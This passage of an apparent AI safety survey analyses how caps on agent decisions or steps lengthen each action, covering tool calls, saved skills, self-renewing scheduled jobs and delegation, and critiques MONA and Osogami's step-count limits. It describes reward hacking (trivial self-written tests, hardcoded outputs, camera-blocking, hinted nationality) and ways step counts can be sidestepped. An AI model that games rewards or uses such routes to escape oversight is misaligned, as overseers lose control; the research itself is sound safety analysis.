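In all four games, scores rose as the charge increased to 0.020 and fell at 0.030. The pattern was much less regular when the learner also counted later charges. In Asterix, for example, the score was 700 at 0.010 and 8,700 at 0.025. The scores come without a measure of spread between runs, so they are better evidence that some charge helps than that any particular value is best.

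If the penalty $\eta$ for switching options is large enough to outweigh every gain from switching, the learner has a reason to let one option run forever.

### Why fewer decisions mean longer ones

A simple model shows how a charge affects the best length for an action. Suppose an agent chooses a command and holds it for $k$ steps without looking at the result. Each decision costs $c$, which is $c/k$ per step. Mistakes accumulate while the agent isn't looking, and suppose they cost $ak$ per step, where $a$ is larger in a less predictable environment. The total cost per step is

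$$\frac{c}{k} + ak$$

and it is lowest at $k = \sqrt{c/a}$. With $a$ = 0.001 and $c$ = 0.1, the best length is 10 steps. If the charge rises to 0.4, it is 20 steps. If decisions are free, the best length is the shortest one allowed.

A cap on the number of decisions has a similar effect. If a task takes $N$ primitive actions and the agent may make at most $K$ decisions, it can finish only if its decisions last at least $N/K$ actions on average. To walk sixty steps, an agent must average at least twelve steps per decision with a cap of five, and twenty with a cap of three. Training that rewards only finished tasks therefore rewards sequences of at least this average length, so a cap meant to restrict the agent also pushes it to commit for longer between decisions.

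### Agents that choose how long to act

Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *When to Sense and Control?*, tested both a penalty for each interaction and a cap on the number of interactions. They were motivated by problems such as running a greenhouse or treating a patient, where every inspection and every change of settings takes somebody's time. At each interaction, their agent measures the state of the system, then chooses a control setting and how long to hold it. It doesn't observe the system again until that time is up, whereas an agent following an option can react at every step. The duration must lie between a minimum and a maximum, and the episode has a fixed length.

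In one test, the agent had to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum. With a penalty of 0.1 per interaction, the number of interactions in an episode fell from 200 to 24, so each action lasted about eight times as long on average. The agent held the maximum torque for long periods on the way up and made shorter, more frequent corrections at the top, where the pendulum falls over easily. It still solved the task when limited to five interactions. If the episode length was unchanged, each action then lasted forty of the original intervals on average.

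Higher charges reduced the number of interactions in both the pendulum and greenhouse tasks, generally with a slight loss of reward. In the greenhouse, the number fell sharply without affecting performance. More random disturbance generally led to more interactions, as the simple model predicts for a larger $a$. With a cap, agents that chose their own durations outperformed agents that spaced the same number of interactions evenly, especially when the cap was tight.

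In these experiments, the fixed episode length, not the cap on interactions, limited how long the agent controlled the system. The agent spread its five decisions over the whole episode. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) uses the same setting, with a fixed penalty for every interaction.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, applied a hard cap on decisions to a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. At each decision, the model proposes eight actions and chooses to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight before looking again. Each decision uses one unit of the budget however many actions it covers. The model first learned from example solutions, but the part that chooses the length was trained only in a second stage, by reinforcement learning under the cap. In that stage, an episode that ran out of decisions earned no reward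 for success. The model's input included neither the budget nor the number of decisions left.

The tests used ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a sliding-tile puzzle and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. Li and colleagues compared the learned lengths with the best fixed length between one and eight, which they picked for each setting after seeing the results.

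| Setting | Decision budget | Success, best fixed length | Success, learned length | Share of decisions lasting eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 15 | 45.3% | 60.9% | 10.9% |
| Sokoban | 6 | 32.8% | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 9 | 45.7% | 54.3% | 30.2% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 9 | 38.5% | 48.7% | 69.0% |
| ScienceWorld, short | 6 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 9 | 58.2% | 69.1% | 82.9% |
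| ScienceWorld, long | 18 | 44.3% | 57.4% | 66.4% |

The model chose the maximum length more often than any other in five of the seven settings. The long ScienceWorld tasks show why a limit on decisions rewards long actions. Their example solutions take between 35 and 153 actions, but the model can make only 18 decisions. At one action per decision, it could take only 18 actions. The learned policy averaged about six actions per decision on these tasks, so it could take more than a hundred.

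Li and colleagues don't compare the lengths that the same model learns under tighter and looser budgets, so their results don't show how much of the preference for eight actions comes from the cap. In the medium ScienceWorld tasks, the policy chose eight actions, the longest option, in 82.9% of decisions, and its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than when it always used eight.

A training method can also favour long action sequences without an explicit cap on decisions or a penalty for each one. Yang and colleagues apply a discount factor once per call to the model when they assign credit for success. This is the same kind of discounting that made the far reward attractive in the two-reward example. With a factor of 0.95 and a task that takes thirty commands, the first decision gets about 23% of the credit for success if each call issues one command, and about 77% if each call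 issues five.

With longer sequences, the agent checks its progress less often. In one ScienceWorld task, an agent had to test whether an apricot conducts electricity and then put it in the box for conductors or the one for non-conductors. With the length fixed at eight, it planned the test and the answer in one sequence. Every attempt to connect the circuit failed, but the agent didn't see the error messages until it had already put the apricot in the conductor box. The task ended in failure with 15 of 18 decisions left, so Li and colleagues attribute the failure to answering before seeing the evidence rather than to a lack of budget. A cap that encourages longer sequences makes this kind of mistake more likely.

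### When a cap doesn't lengthen actions

The argument applies only if the agent can choose longer actions. All of these systems limit how long an action can last, and this limit corresponds to $k_{\max}$ in the bound on covered time. Li and colleagues' model can carry out at most eight actions per decision, so a budget of six decisions covers at most 48 actions, however strongly training favours long sequences.

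The agent also has to keep learning while the cap applies, because it may do worse if the cap is imposed after training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that take several turns. The trained models clearly did better when the tests allowed many turns. When the tests allowed only a few, the advantage shrank, and the original models did better on some tasks, even where the tasks were still solvable within the limit. Asking a model to choose its own sequence length doesn't reliably help either. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8% of Li and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles when it chose the length itself and 43.8% with the best fixed length they tried. In the short ScienceWorld tasks, it succeeded in 46.3% when it chose and 58.2% with the best fixed length.

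These experiments also cap how many decisions an agent carries out. A cap on planning depth gives a learner the same incentive only if the options are trained on the reward that the capped planner earns. Options learned from an internal reward, as in the successor-representation methods, can still get longer under such a cap, but the cap doesn't cause this.

The argument doesn't apply to a fixed set of options that people have reviewed. A cap may still make the agent prefer the longer options in the set, but it can't create new ones, so the maximum time a plan can cover doesn't change from what the reviewers calculated. This holds only if the agent can't make new options from the reviewed ones. Machado and colleagues describe the option keyboard, which combines existing options into a far larger number of new ones without further learning. Reviewing the original options one by one would not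 cover these combinations.

Some agents have no fixed set of longer actions to review. SPACE uses its library of programs only during training, and the finished agent writes its command sequences directly. Li and colleagues' model can choose from 5,698 commands in ALFWorld, so there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of eight commands. That is too many to check individually, but a reviewer can still check that the system never carries out more than eight actions per decision.

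## Tool calls, scheduled jobs and delegated agents as single steps

The cap of eight actions per decision in the last section is easy to check because every command in a sequence is a small operation. Language-model agents in everyday use have more powerful commands. These agents run in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and writes a request to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The surrounding software then carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. Developers usually count one round of this loop as a step. A step may fetch a single web page or start a job that runs for a week.

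### Programs as single actions

Many agents write each request in a fixed format that names one tool. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeAct, a method in which the model writes a Python program instead. If an agent has to check the stock of 200 products, one lookup per request takes 200 steps, but with code the model can write a short loop that makes all 200 lookups in one step. The Python interpreter runs the program without calling the model again until the program ends or fails.

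A program can also contain conditions, such as "if the product is out of stock, look up the supplier". Unlike the fixed lists of movements in early planning research, it can react to what it finds, but only in the ways the model wrote beforehand.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues wrote 82 tasks, most of which need several tools, in areas such as finance and travel planning. They gave 17 language models at most ten turns per task and compared code with two fixed formats, plain text and JSON, a common notation for structured data. For 12 of the 17 models, code had the highest success rate or tied for it. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It averaged 5.5 turns with code, 7.6 with JSON and 7.7 with text.

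Failed attempts push these averages up, because an attempt normally ended only with a correct answer or at the tenth turn. If every failure lasted ten turns, GPT-4 took about 4.0 turns on the tasks it solved with code and 5.7 on those it solved with text, so the higher success rate doesn't fully explain why code took fewer turns. On a separate test where each request used a single tool call, the same model did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Code's advantage on the longer tasks therefore probably comes from combining several operations in one step. Several weaker models used almost all ten turns in every format and solved almost nothing.

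The ten-turn limit would count a program that runs for a second the same as one that runs for a month. No general method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so a designer who wants control to return by a certain time has to add a timeout.

### Skills the agent saves for later

An agent can also save a program and call it by name in later tasks. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI, a web-browsing agent that does this. The agent first attempts a task with basic operations such as clicking and typing. If a language model judges the attempt successful, the system writes short programs that each perform part of the task. One of them, search_product, clicks on a shop's search box, types the query and presses Enter.

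The system then tries the task again with the new programs in place of the separate operations. It saves the programs the agent called only if the second attempt succeeds and every call changed something on the page. The programs passed this check 15.6% of the time. A saved skill joins the agent's set of actions and can become part of later skills, just as options can be made from earlier options.

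Wang and colleagues compared three agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with no skills, one that kept written notes on how to do things, and ASI. They tested the agents on WebArena, a standard set of 812 tasks on practice websites, and on longer tasks that combine several jobs. On the longer tasks, they measured success as the share of checkpoints an agent reached.

| Tasks | Measure | No skills | Written notes | Saved programs |
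|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Steps | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| WebArena | Success | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Longer tasks, average of five sites | Steps | 24.5 | 20.6 | 15.0 |
| Longer tasks, average of five sites | Checkpoints reached | 41.3% | 59.5% | 80.2% |

An agent with written notes still has to make every click itself, and on WebArena it took slightly more steps than the agent without notes. Saved programs cut steps by 11% on WebArena and 39% on the longer tasks, compared with the agent without skills. On the shopping site, most of the gain in success came from testing the skills. The success rate rose from 32.6% with untested notes to 39.0% with notes based on tested programs, and to 40.1% when the agent could call the programs directly.

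In one of the longer tasks, the agent had to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit before finishing. With written notes it took 27 steps, and with saved programs (ASI) it took four. The limit was the same in all three cases, but ASI could have done the job a dozen times within it.

The browser software carries out the operations in a skill, and control returns after the last one. These skills were short, each replacing three to six steps in the address task. A reviewer can count the operations in a skill without loops by reading its code and that of any skills it calls. Longer skills may stop working when the website changes. A skill for sorting products failed on a real shop's website because the site used a side panel where the practice site had a drop-down menu.

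### Jobs that run later

When a model runs a program or a skill, it waits for the result. When it schedules a job, it can continue as soon as the job is scheduled, and the work happens later. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a tool for this called CronCreate. The model, Claude, calls it with a schedule, a set of instructions, and a choice between running them once or repeatedly. A scheduler then starts Claude with those instructions whenever they are due and Claude is idle.

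A task that repeats every five minutes can run 2,016 times in a week. If each run takes ten actions, the single call that scheduled the task leads to about 20,000 actions. Claude Code allows at most 50 scheduled tasks per session and deletes repeating tasks after seven days, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". *Claude Code Deep Dive*, by the blogger the-gigi (2026), described the same limit of 50 tasks in March 2026, but repeating tasks then expired after three days. Anthropic has since more than doubled the time that one call can cover, but a rule that counts calls would still count it as one.

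The seven-day limit applies to each task separately. Anthropic advises users who need more time to cancel and recreate a task before it expires. If a scheduled run is allowed to create its own replacement, the chain of tasks has no end date.

Claude Code has two other kinds of scheduled task with different limits. Desktop tasks run on the user's machine without an open session, but according to Anthropic they start only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's computers by default and can run even when the user's laptop is closed.

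| Kind of task | Needs an open session | Needs the user's computer on | Shortest interval | Time limit on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a session | Yes | Yes | 1 minute | 7 days |
| Desktop | No | Yes | 1 minute | Can run longer than 7 days |
| Cloud | No | No | 1 hour | None stated |

For cloud tasks, Anthropic limits how many runs can start per hour and counts each run towards the user's subscription. Its documentation gives no maximum running time for a run. An hourly task would start 8,760 runs in a year. Each run is a full agent session that can execute commands and use connected services such as Slack, and it may stop to wait for a person's approval. A user can pause or delete the task at any time.

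### Work handed to another agent

Any software with the right password can start a cloud task without a schedule by sending a web request, and the reply contains the address of the new session. If that software is an agent, it has delegated a task to another agent in one step. Many systems also let an agent give tasks to subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own instructions. The first agent may wait for a report or do other work in the meantime.

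Unlike a program, a delegated agent makes its own decisions. One agent's plan may contain a single decision, "have someone fix the failing tests", while the agent it delegates to plans and replans dozens of times. A cap on the first agent's planning depth doesn't restrict the second unless the cap applies to every agent in the system.

A cap on steps per agent has the same weakness. Suppose every agent can take ten steps and use each one to start another agent. The first agent can start ten agents, which can take 100 steps in total. If those agents delegate too, the next level can take 1,000. The total grows like the $H^L$ of the subgoal hierarchies, but those hierarchies have a fixed number of levels. If agents can keep delegating, only a limit on levels or total steps stops the growth. Osogami therefore proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents together.

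Delegation can also shorten the time a task takes without reducing the amount of work. Ten agents that each work for an hour in parallel do ten hours of work in one hour. If the delegating agent has to wait for each one to finish before starting the next, the same work takes ten hours.

### Calls that return before the work is done

In earlier sections, an agent ran only one option at a time. In the simplest arrangement, known as call-and-return, the agent waits for the option to end. This describes a model that waits for a Python program to finish, but not one whose scheduled task is still running when it makes its next decision.

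*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2013, first presented in 2001) extends options so that an agent can choose a set of them to run in parallel at each decision. No two options in the set may change the same part of the state. A robot can walk to a door while it gets out a key, because walking changes its position and the other option changes only the state of the key. Under this condition, a planner can calculate the result of running options together from separate models of each. Two agents editing the same file would violate the condition.

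The agent also needs a rule for when to make its next decision, and the 2001 model has two. Under the "any" rule, the agent decides again as soon as one option ends, and it interrupts the others. Under the "all" rule, it waits for every option to end. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan prove that with either rule the agent still faces a semi-Markov decision process, so standard planning methods apply.

In one test, an agent had to cross a building with locked doors. An agent that ran one option at a time walked to a door, then waited six steps while it got the key ready. An agent that ran the walking and key options together started getting the key ready on the way.

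*Learning to Take Concurrent Actions*, by Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, adds a third rule, "continue", which fits scheduled tasks. The agent decides again as soon as one option ends, but the others keep running and it can start new ones. Suppose an agent starts three options that would take 2, 5 and 30 minutes. Under "any", its next decision comes after 2 minutes, and the other two options stop. Under "all", it comes after 30 minutes. Under "continue", it comes after 2 minutes, with two options still running. If the plan contains only two more decisions, each starting a two-minute option, it ends after 6 minutes, 24 minutes before the longest option finishes.

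To choose well under "continue", the agent has to know both the current state and which options are still running. Claude Code's CronList tool provides part of this information by listing the session's scheduled tasks.

In theory, the best policy under "any" is at least as good as the best under "continue", which is at least as good as the best under "all". An agent that interrupts everything can choose the same options again, and it loses no progress because these options depend only on the current state. An interrupted file transfer that has to start from the beginning would lose progress.

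The three rules were tested in a building where each door had two locks and the agent needed two keys. Under each rule, agents that ran options in parallel reached the goal in fewer steps than an agent that ran one at a time. Agents using "all" made fewer decisions than agents using "any" but took more time to reach the goal.

With call-and-return, we could calculate covered time by adding up how long the planner waited for each decision. With processes that keep running, we need two durations for each decision. Let $w_i$ be the time until control returns after decision $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be how long the process it started keeps running, which is at least as long as $w_i$. Decision $i$ starts at time

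$$t_i = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_{i-1}$$

and the last process ends at

$$T = \max_i \, (t_i + \ell_i)$$

If the planner always waits, $w_i = \ell_i$ and $T$ is the sum of the durations, as before. If a plan has five decisions that each return after one second, the planner waits five seconds. If the third decision starts a repeating task that runs for seven days, the covered time is seven days and two seconds.

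The earlier bound of $d\,k_{\max}$ still holds if $k_{\max}$ is the longest time that any process can keep running, but not if it is the longest time a call takes to return, which is easier to measure. In the example, a designer who timed the calls would calculate a maximum of five seconds. The bound also requires that a process can't start another one that outlasts it, which excludes scheduled runs that create their own replacements.

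Whether the agent also plans that far ahead depends on its model of the call. If the model predicts only the state when control returns, a planner with a leaf value of zero ignores everything the task does afterwards, as the robot arm's planner ignored the erased archive. If the model predicts the outcome after seven days, the planner accounts for the whole week in a single decision.

### How long agents run on one instruction

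Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from a person led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. In typical sessions, an instruction led to about five actions for people who knew little about the task and about twelve for experts. When Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do, the average was about 16.

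Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though that threshold has declined somewhat since. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that better models are only part of the reason and that users also came to trust the tool with more ambitious tasks.

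The same study compares these times with an estimate from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. This time horizon is measured in human working time, not in the model's steps or running time. The comparison is also difficult because METR's tests have no users to interrupt the model.

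Anthropic's figures describe interactive use and miss some of the work that one instruction can start. Subagents tend to shorten the measured time because they work in parallel, even if they do more work in total. The 400,000 sessions exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If Claude spends 45 seconds setting up a task that then repeats for a week, the measured time is still 45 seconds.

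## Safety proposals that count steps

A single tool call can start a week of work, so a safety rule that counts steps depends heavily on what counts as a step. Two proposals from 2025 have this problem. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, limits how many steps of later reward can shape each of an agent's actions. Osogami's rule for regulators limits how many actions an agent may take before a person gets involved.

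### Training each step separately

Reward hacking happens when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. A chatbot can flatter its user to get a good rating in one step, but an agent needs at least two to disable a sensor and later collect reward that the sensor would have blocked. Disabling the sensor earns nothing at the time, so training teaches the agent to do it only if the later reward counts towards that step.

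In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward does count. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and it trains the agent to choose the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximises only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and the approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Any foresight that training adds therefore comes from the overseer.

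MONA caps the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps over which training credits an action with later reward. It does not cap planning depth or the number of actions, so the trained agent can still take many steps in a row and may still plan. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, and that MONA removes this incentive. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for example by making a harmful action look useful to the person who rates it.

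The approval plays the same role as the leaf value in a planner that looks one decision ahead. Farquhar and colleagues show that perfect approval, like a perfect leaf value, makes the agent do as well as one trained on the whole task.

For the foresight to come from a human, the overseer has to judge whether a plan seems good without seeing how it turns out. In one experiment, researchers deliberately broke this rule. An agent summarised loan applications, and a second model, which was no longer being trained, made each decision from the summary. The approval for each summary was the reward for the resulting decision, and that reward favoured some nationalities. The agent learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, so the hack returned even though training still optimised one step at a time.

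### Tests that the agent writes itself

The clearest test of MONA uses coding problems with two steps. The agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes ten test cases for a problem, each with an input and the expected output. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but it isn't instructed to consider how well they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program and is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for each character of code. The setup represents work that people can't fully check, where they rely on the agent to help define success.

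The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial. In an interview with Filan (2025) for the podcast AXRP, David Lindner, one of MONA's lead researchers, gave the example of a program that counts something in a list. The agent writes tests only for special cases such as an empty list, for which the answer is zero, and then writes a program that always returns zero.

The experiment compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, using the same rewards and ten runs of each. The only difference was that ordinary training also counted the reward for the program towards the choice of tests. Agents trained this way learned to write overly simple tests, scoring highly on these but badly on a better, held-out set. MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on the held-out tests.

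Filan asked why MONA agents don't write trivial tests too, since trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones if the scoring model rewarded only correctness. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also scores more comprehensive tests somewhat higher, and that the team had not run the experiment with correctness alone. MONA removed the reward for setting up the hack, but the agents probably wrote thorough tests because of a mild bias in the scoring model.

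The researchers also designed the experiment to make the hack easier to learn. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. According to *MONA three month later*, an update by the same team, the model rarely hacked at all in early versions, and both training methods produced safe behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to such hacks elsewhere.

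### Lengthening the horizon

A variant called M-step myopia counts the rewards of several steps. Written so that $M = 1$ gives back the one-step objective, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right]$$

The formula has the same form as the one for receding-horizon planning, with $M$ in place of the planning depth and the approval in place of the leaf value. Nearby rewards count almost fully and rewards beyond the horizon don't count at all, whereas a discount factor reduces the influence of later rewards gradually.

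Farquhar and colleagues tested different horizons in a small grid, usually four cells by four, with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 on every step when it doesn't. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The agent can push in both if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

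Blocking the camera takes a few steps, and the reward for it comes only when the second box falls. A planner with a short horizon does not count that reward. When the approval came from a policy that pushes in one box, agents with a horizon of one step did what the designers wanted, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

Longer horizons also tended to improve performance. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, to imitate a less perceptive overseer, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. With no approval, they needed a longer horizon to do it at all. Even with a lot of noise, agents performed well without the hack at some horizon, but a designer would have to find that horizon. According to the update, MONA can also remove a hack that an agent already knows. The researchers started training from a policy that blocked the camera, and the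 agent unlearned this behavior under MONA.

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent with a horizon of one step earns a total of 91, and an agent with a horizon of two earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along one path and −1, 10 and −100 along the other would produce these totals. The first path looks better after one step and worse after two, but it is better overall. Similarly, an agent with a short horizon can carry out a multi-step hack if the set-up happens to earn reward by itself. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than an agent searching for hacks.

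As with planning depth, the amount of time a given $M$ covers depends on the length of a step. With thirty-day steps, a three-step horizon would be enough for training to favour the takeover in the first section's example.

### Where a step ends

In MONA, a step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could use to choose its next action. Most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request. By this definition, a Python program that makes 200 lookups is one step, because the agent gets no result until the program returns.

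Moving the boundary between steps can undo the protection. Suppose that, in the coding task, the scoring model gives varied tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8. The agent's program passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. In the experiment, the score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Leaving out the charge for code length, the rewards are as follows:

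| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.69 | 1.08 |

When the agent writes the tests and the program in two separate steps, the test-writing step earns 0.09 for varied tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so MONA favours the varied tests. If the agent writes both in a single response, that step earns the total, and MONA favours the trivial tests, as ordinary training does. The text and the scores are the same in both cases.

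Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. They argue that people can usually detect and prevent these more easily than multi-step hacks. One such hack occurred in their coding task, where the agent wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner told Filan that the penalty for code length was meant to prevent this.

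Lindner also explained why a single step should be easier to oversee. If the size of a step is fixed, an agent has many more ways to mislead an overseer in ten steps than in one. Over a long run, it can also move by small, slightly odd steps into situations that people don't understand, where they are more likely to trust the numerical reward. This argument compares one step with ten of the same size, so it doesn't cover the comparison between ten small steps and one large step that contains them. For that comparison, Farquhar and colleagues only hypothesize that several steps tend to be harder to judge than one step of similar total length, because the agent can change course after each response. They add that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to judge.

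They therefore advise designers to shrink the step until they can evaluate it accurately. The step should also be too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to have an unacceptably dangerous effect. For a weak agent, that might still be a long step. For strongly superhuman systems, they write, a short enough step may be a strong constraint, and its size is uncertain. A designer who gives an agent a more powerful tool may therefore have to choose a shorter step.

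Some actions are too dangerous to allow, however short they are. The robot arm in the first section erased the only copy of an archive by pressing one key, and dividing that movement into shorter steps would not have prevented the loss. A designer has to make such actions unavailable to the agent, and Osogami's proposal starts with this requirement.

### Adding one action at a time

Osogami shares Cohen and colleagues' worry about long-term planners, but his rule applies only to an agent's actions, regardless of how developers built it. He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take $T$ actions in a row. An agent that needs more has to consult a person or stop.

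The argument assumes that a sequence of $T-1$ actions is strongly acceptable and leaves the world in a state that is just as safe as before, and that no single action from such a state leads to catastrophe. The last action in a sequence of $T$ therefore starts from a safe state and can't cause a catastrophe by itself.

This reasoning shows only that sequences of length $T$ are acceptable. To allow $T+1$, regulators would need evidence that length $T$ is strongly acceptable, so they can't raise the limit by logic alone. Osogami suggests letting agents work at the new length for a period, then reclassifying that length as strongly acceptable if their behaviour gives no cause for concern. If every extension took a month, raising the limit from 10 actions to 100 would take seven and a half years. He writes that the intention is to slow the growth of autonomy.

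He counts actions because nobody can observe the full state of the world or list every condition that might lead to a catastrophe. Developers choose which actions an agent has, and the agent's software can record them. But the evidence has to hold for any sequence of actions from any normal starting point. With ten possible actions, there are a billion sequences of nine, and agents would try only some of them. Ten thousand runs without a disaster would show only that the rate of disasters on such runs is probably below about one in 3,300, which is not reassuring if a disaster means extinction.

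For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with a tree or, in more complex cases, a graph that links their actions. A graph of $N$ actions is acceptable if all graphs of $N-1$ actions are strongly acceptable. Suppose an agent takes four actions, and the fourth starts two subagents that take six actions each. The longest chain contains ten actions, but the graph contains sixteen, because both subagents' actions count toward the limit. Agents without a central controller would have to tell each other what they have done. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

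### When the set of actions changes

Osogami notes that the length of a sequence depends on how developers define the actions. He suggests counting steps that affect the world, such as calls to other software or dealings with people, and leaving out those with little outside effect, such as producing single pieces of text or updating internal notes.

Suppose evidence shows that all sequences of up to nine single commands are strongly acceptable, so regulators allow ten. The developer then gives the agent programs that each run five commands. Ten programs would run fifty commands, far more than the evidence covers. The evidence supports at most two programs in a row, because two already reach the limit of ten commands. If a program can contain a loop with no maximum, the evidence doesn't support running even one.

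The induction still works if it starts again with programs as the actions, but the old limit of ten steps doesn't carry over. The developer has a motive to keep that limit anyway, because larger actions let the agent do more in the same number of steps.

A similar change can happen without anyone adding a tool. Osogami describes an agent that searches for a good sequence of steps and then trains its language model further to perform the whole sequence in one step. He uses this to argue against regulating agents by the computation they use while running, since the newly trained model needs far less of it. His example concerns reasoning, which his rule could leave out of the count. But an agent could also learn to write one program that makes twenty calls to other software, instead of making them one by one.

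To handle changes in the action set, he proposes that developers submit three things for a regulator to judge together: the actions the agent may take, the limit with an explanation of how they measure length, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A developer who adds five-command programs would be changing the submission, and the regulator could ask for new evidence. An agent that saves its own skills, like the web-browsing agent in the previous section, would change its action set after every useful success, so its developer would have to declare each new skill or count the operations inside it.

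Counting operations works well when software can record all of them. If a limit of 100 actions includes the runs of the previous section's five-minute scheduled task, at ten actions each, the agent reaches the limit during the tenth run, less than an hour after making the call. If the agent instead emailed a contractor, the count would miss most of the work, because the email is one action and nobody records the contractor's actions as the agent's.

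Osogami's answer also requires each action to be acceptable by itself in normal conditions. If the set of actions is so open-ended that developers can't establish this, he considers the agent unfit for deployment. Read strictly, this rules out an agent that can run any program it writes, since every possible program is then a possible action. But his examples of acceptable actions include generating a document and using an outside tool, and both could cover a great deal if read loosely. For instance, a document can contain instructions that people carry out for months.

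### Judging a single long step

Both proposals need someone who can judge a single long step, including all its consequences. In MONA, an overseer rates each step during training. Under Osogami's rule, developers and a regulator assess every permitted action before deployment. Counting steps doesn't help if these people can't judge them well.

Longer steps aren't always harder to judge. A reviewer can read a ten-line program that looks up the stock of 200 products more easily than 200 separate requests. The review is reliable because the program can do only what its code specifies. A list of readable subgoals gives a weaker basis for approval because it leaves out the actions taken to reach them.

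Filan objected to Lindner that long steps become hard to judge when the agent hands work to something that makes its own choices, such as a program that searches for solutions, a company it sets up or another person. An overseer could correctly predict that the task will get done and approve the step, without being able to predict that the method will be harmful. Filan said it would be difficult to forbid agents to create such optimisers because so many things count as one, including, in a sense, a conversation with friends.

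Lindner answered that the overseer in this story approves in advance whatever achieves the stated goal, which in effect brings the final reward forward. The approval then creates the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. He said people who design the approval should avoid this, but he didn't think the team had a general answer.

Asking a more powerful predictor for help can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well a plan will turn out. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hint about nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. *MONA three month later* therefore limits approval to cases where a trusted person can understand how the plan would lead to a good result.

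The safest overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits what the agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prefer overseers who predict how useful a step will be when the agent continues, since people find it easier to evaluate plans than to make them. Such an overseer could approve a research proposal that they would never have thought of. But the overseer might still reject a brilliant step that they can't follow, as human experts might have rejected Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The researchers therefore expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and they don't recommend it for today's systems because they think developers can still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

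## Limits on elapsed time, and effects that outlast them

When nobody can judge everything a single step in a plan might set off, a designer can limit time instead of the number of steps in the plan. The designer can give the agent a fixed number of primitive steps, end each of its options after a set time, or require everything it has started to end at the same time. The agent's objective can also count only the reward that arrives before a deadline. These limits apply even if the agent makes very few decisions, but each needs conditions that don't always hold.

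### Budgets, timeouts and shared clocks

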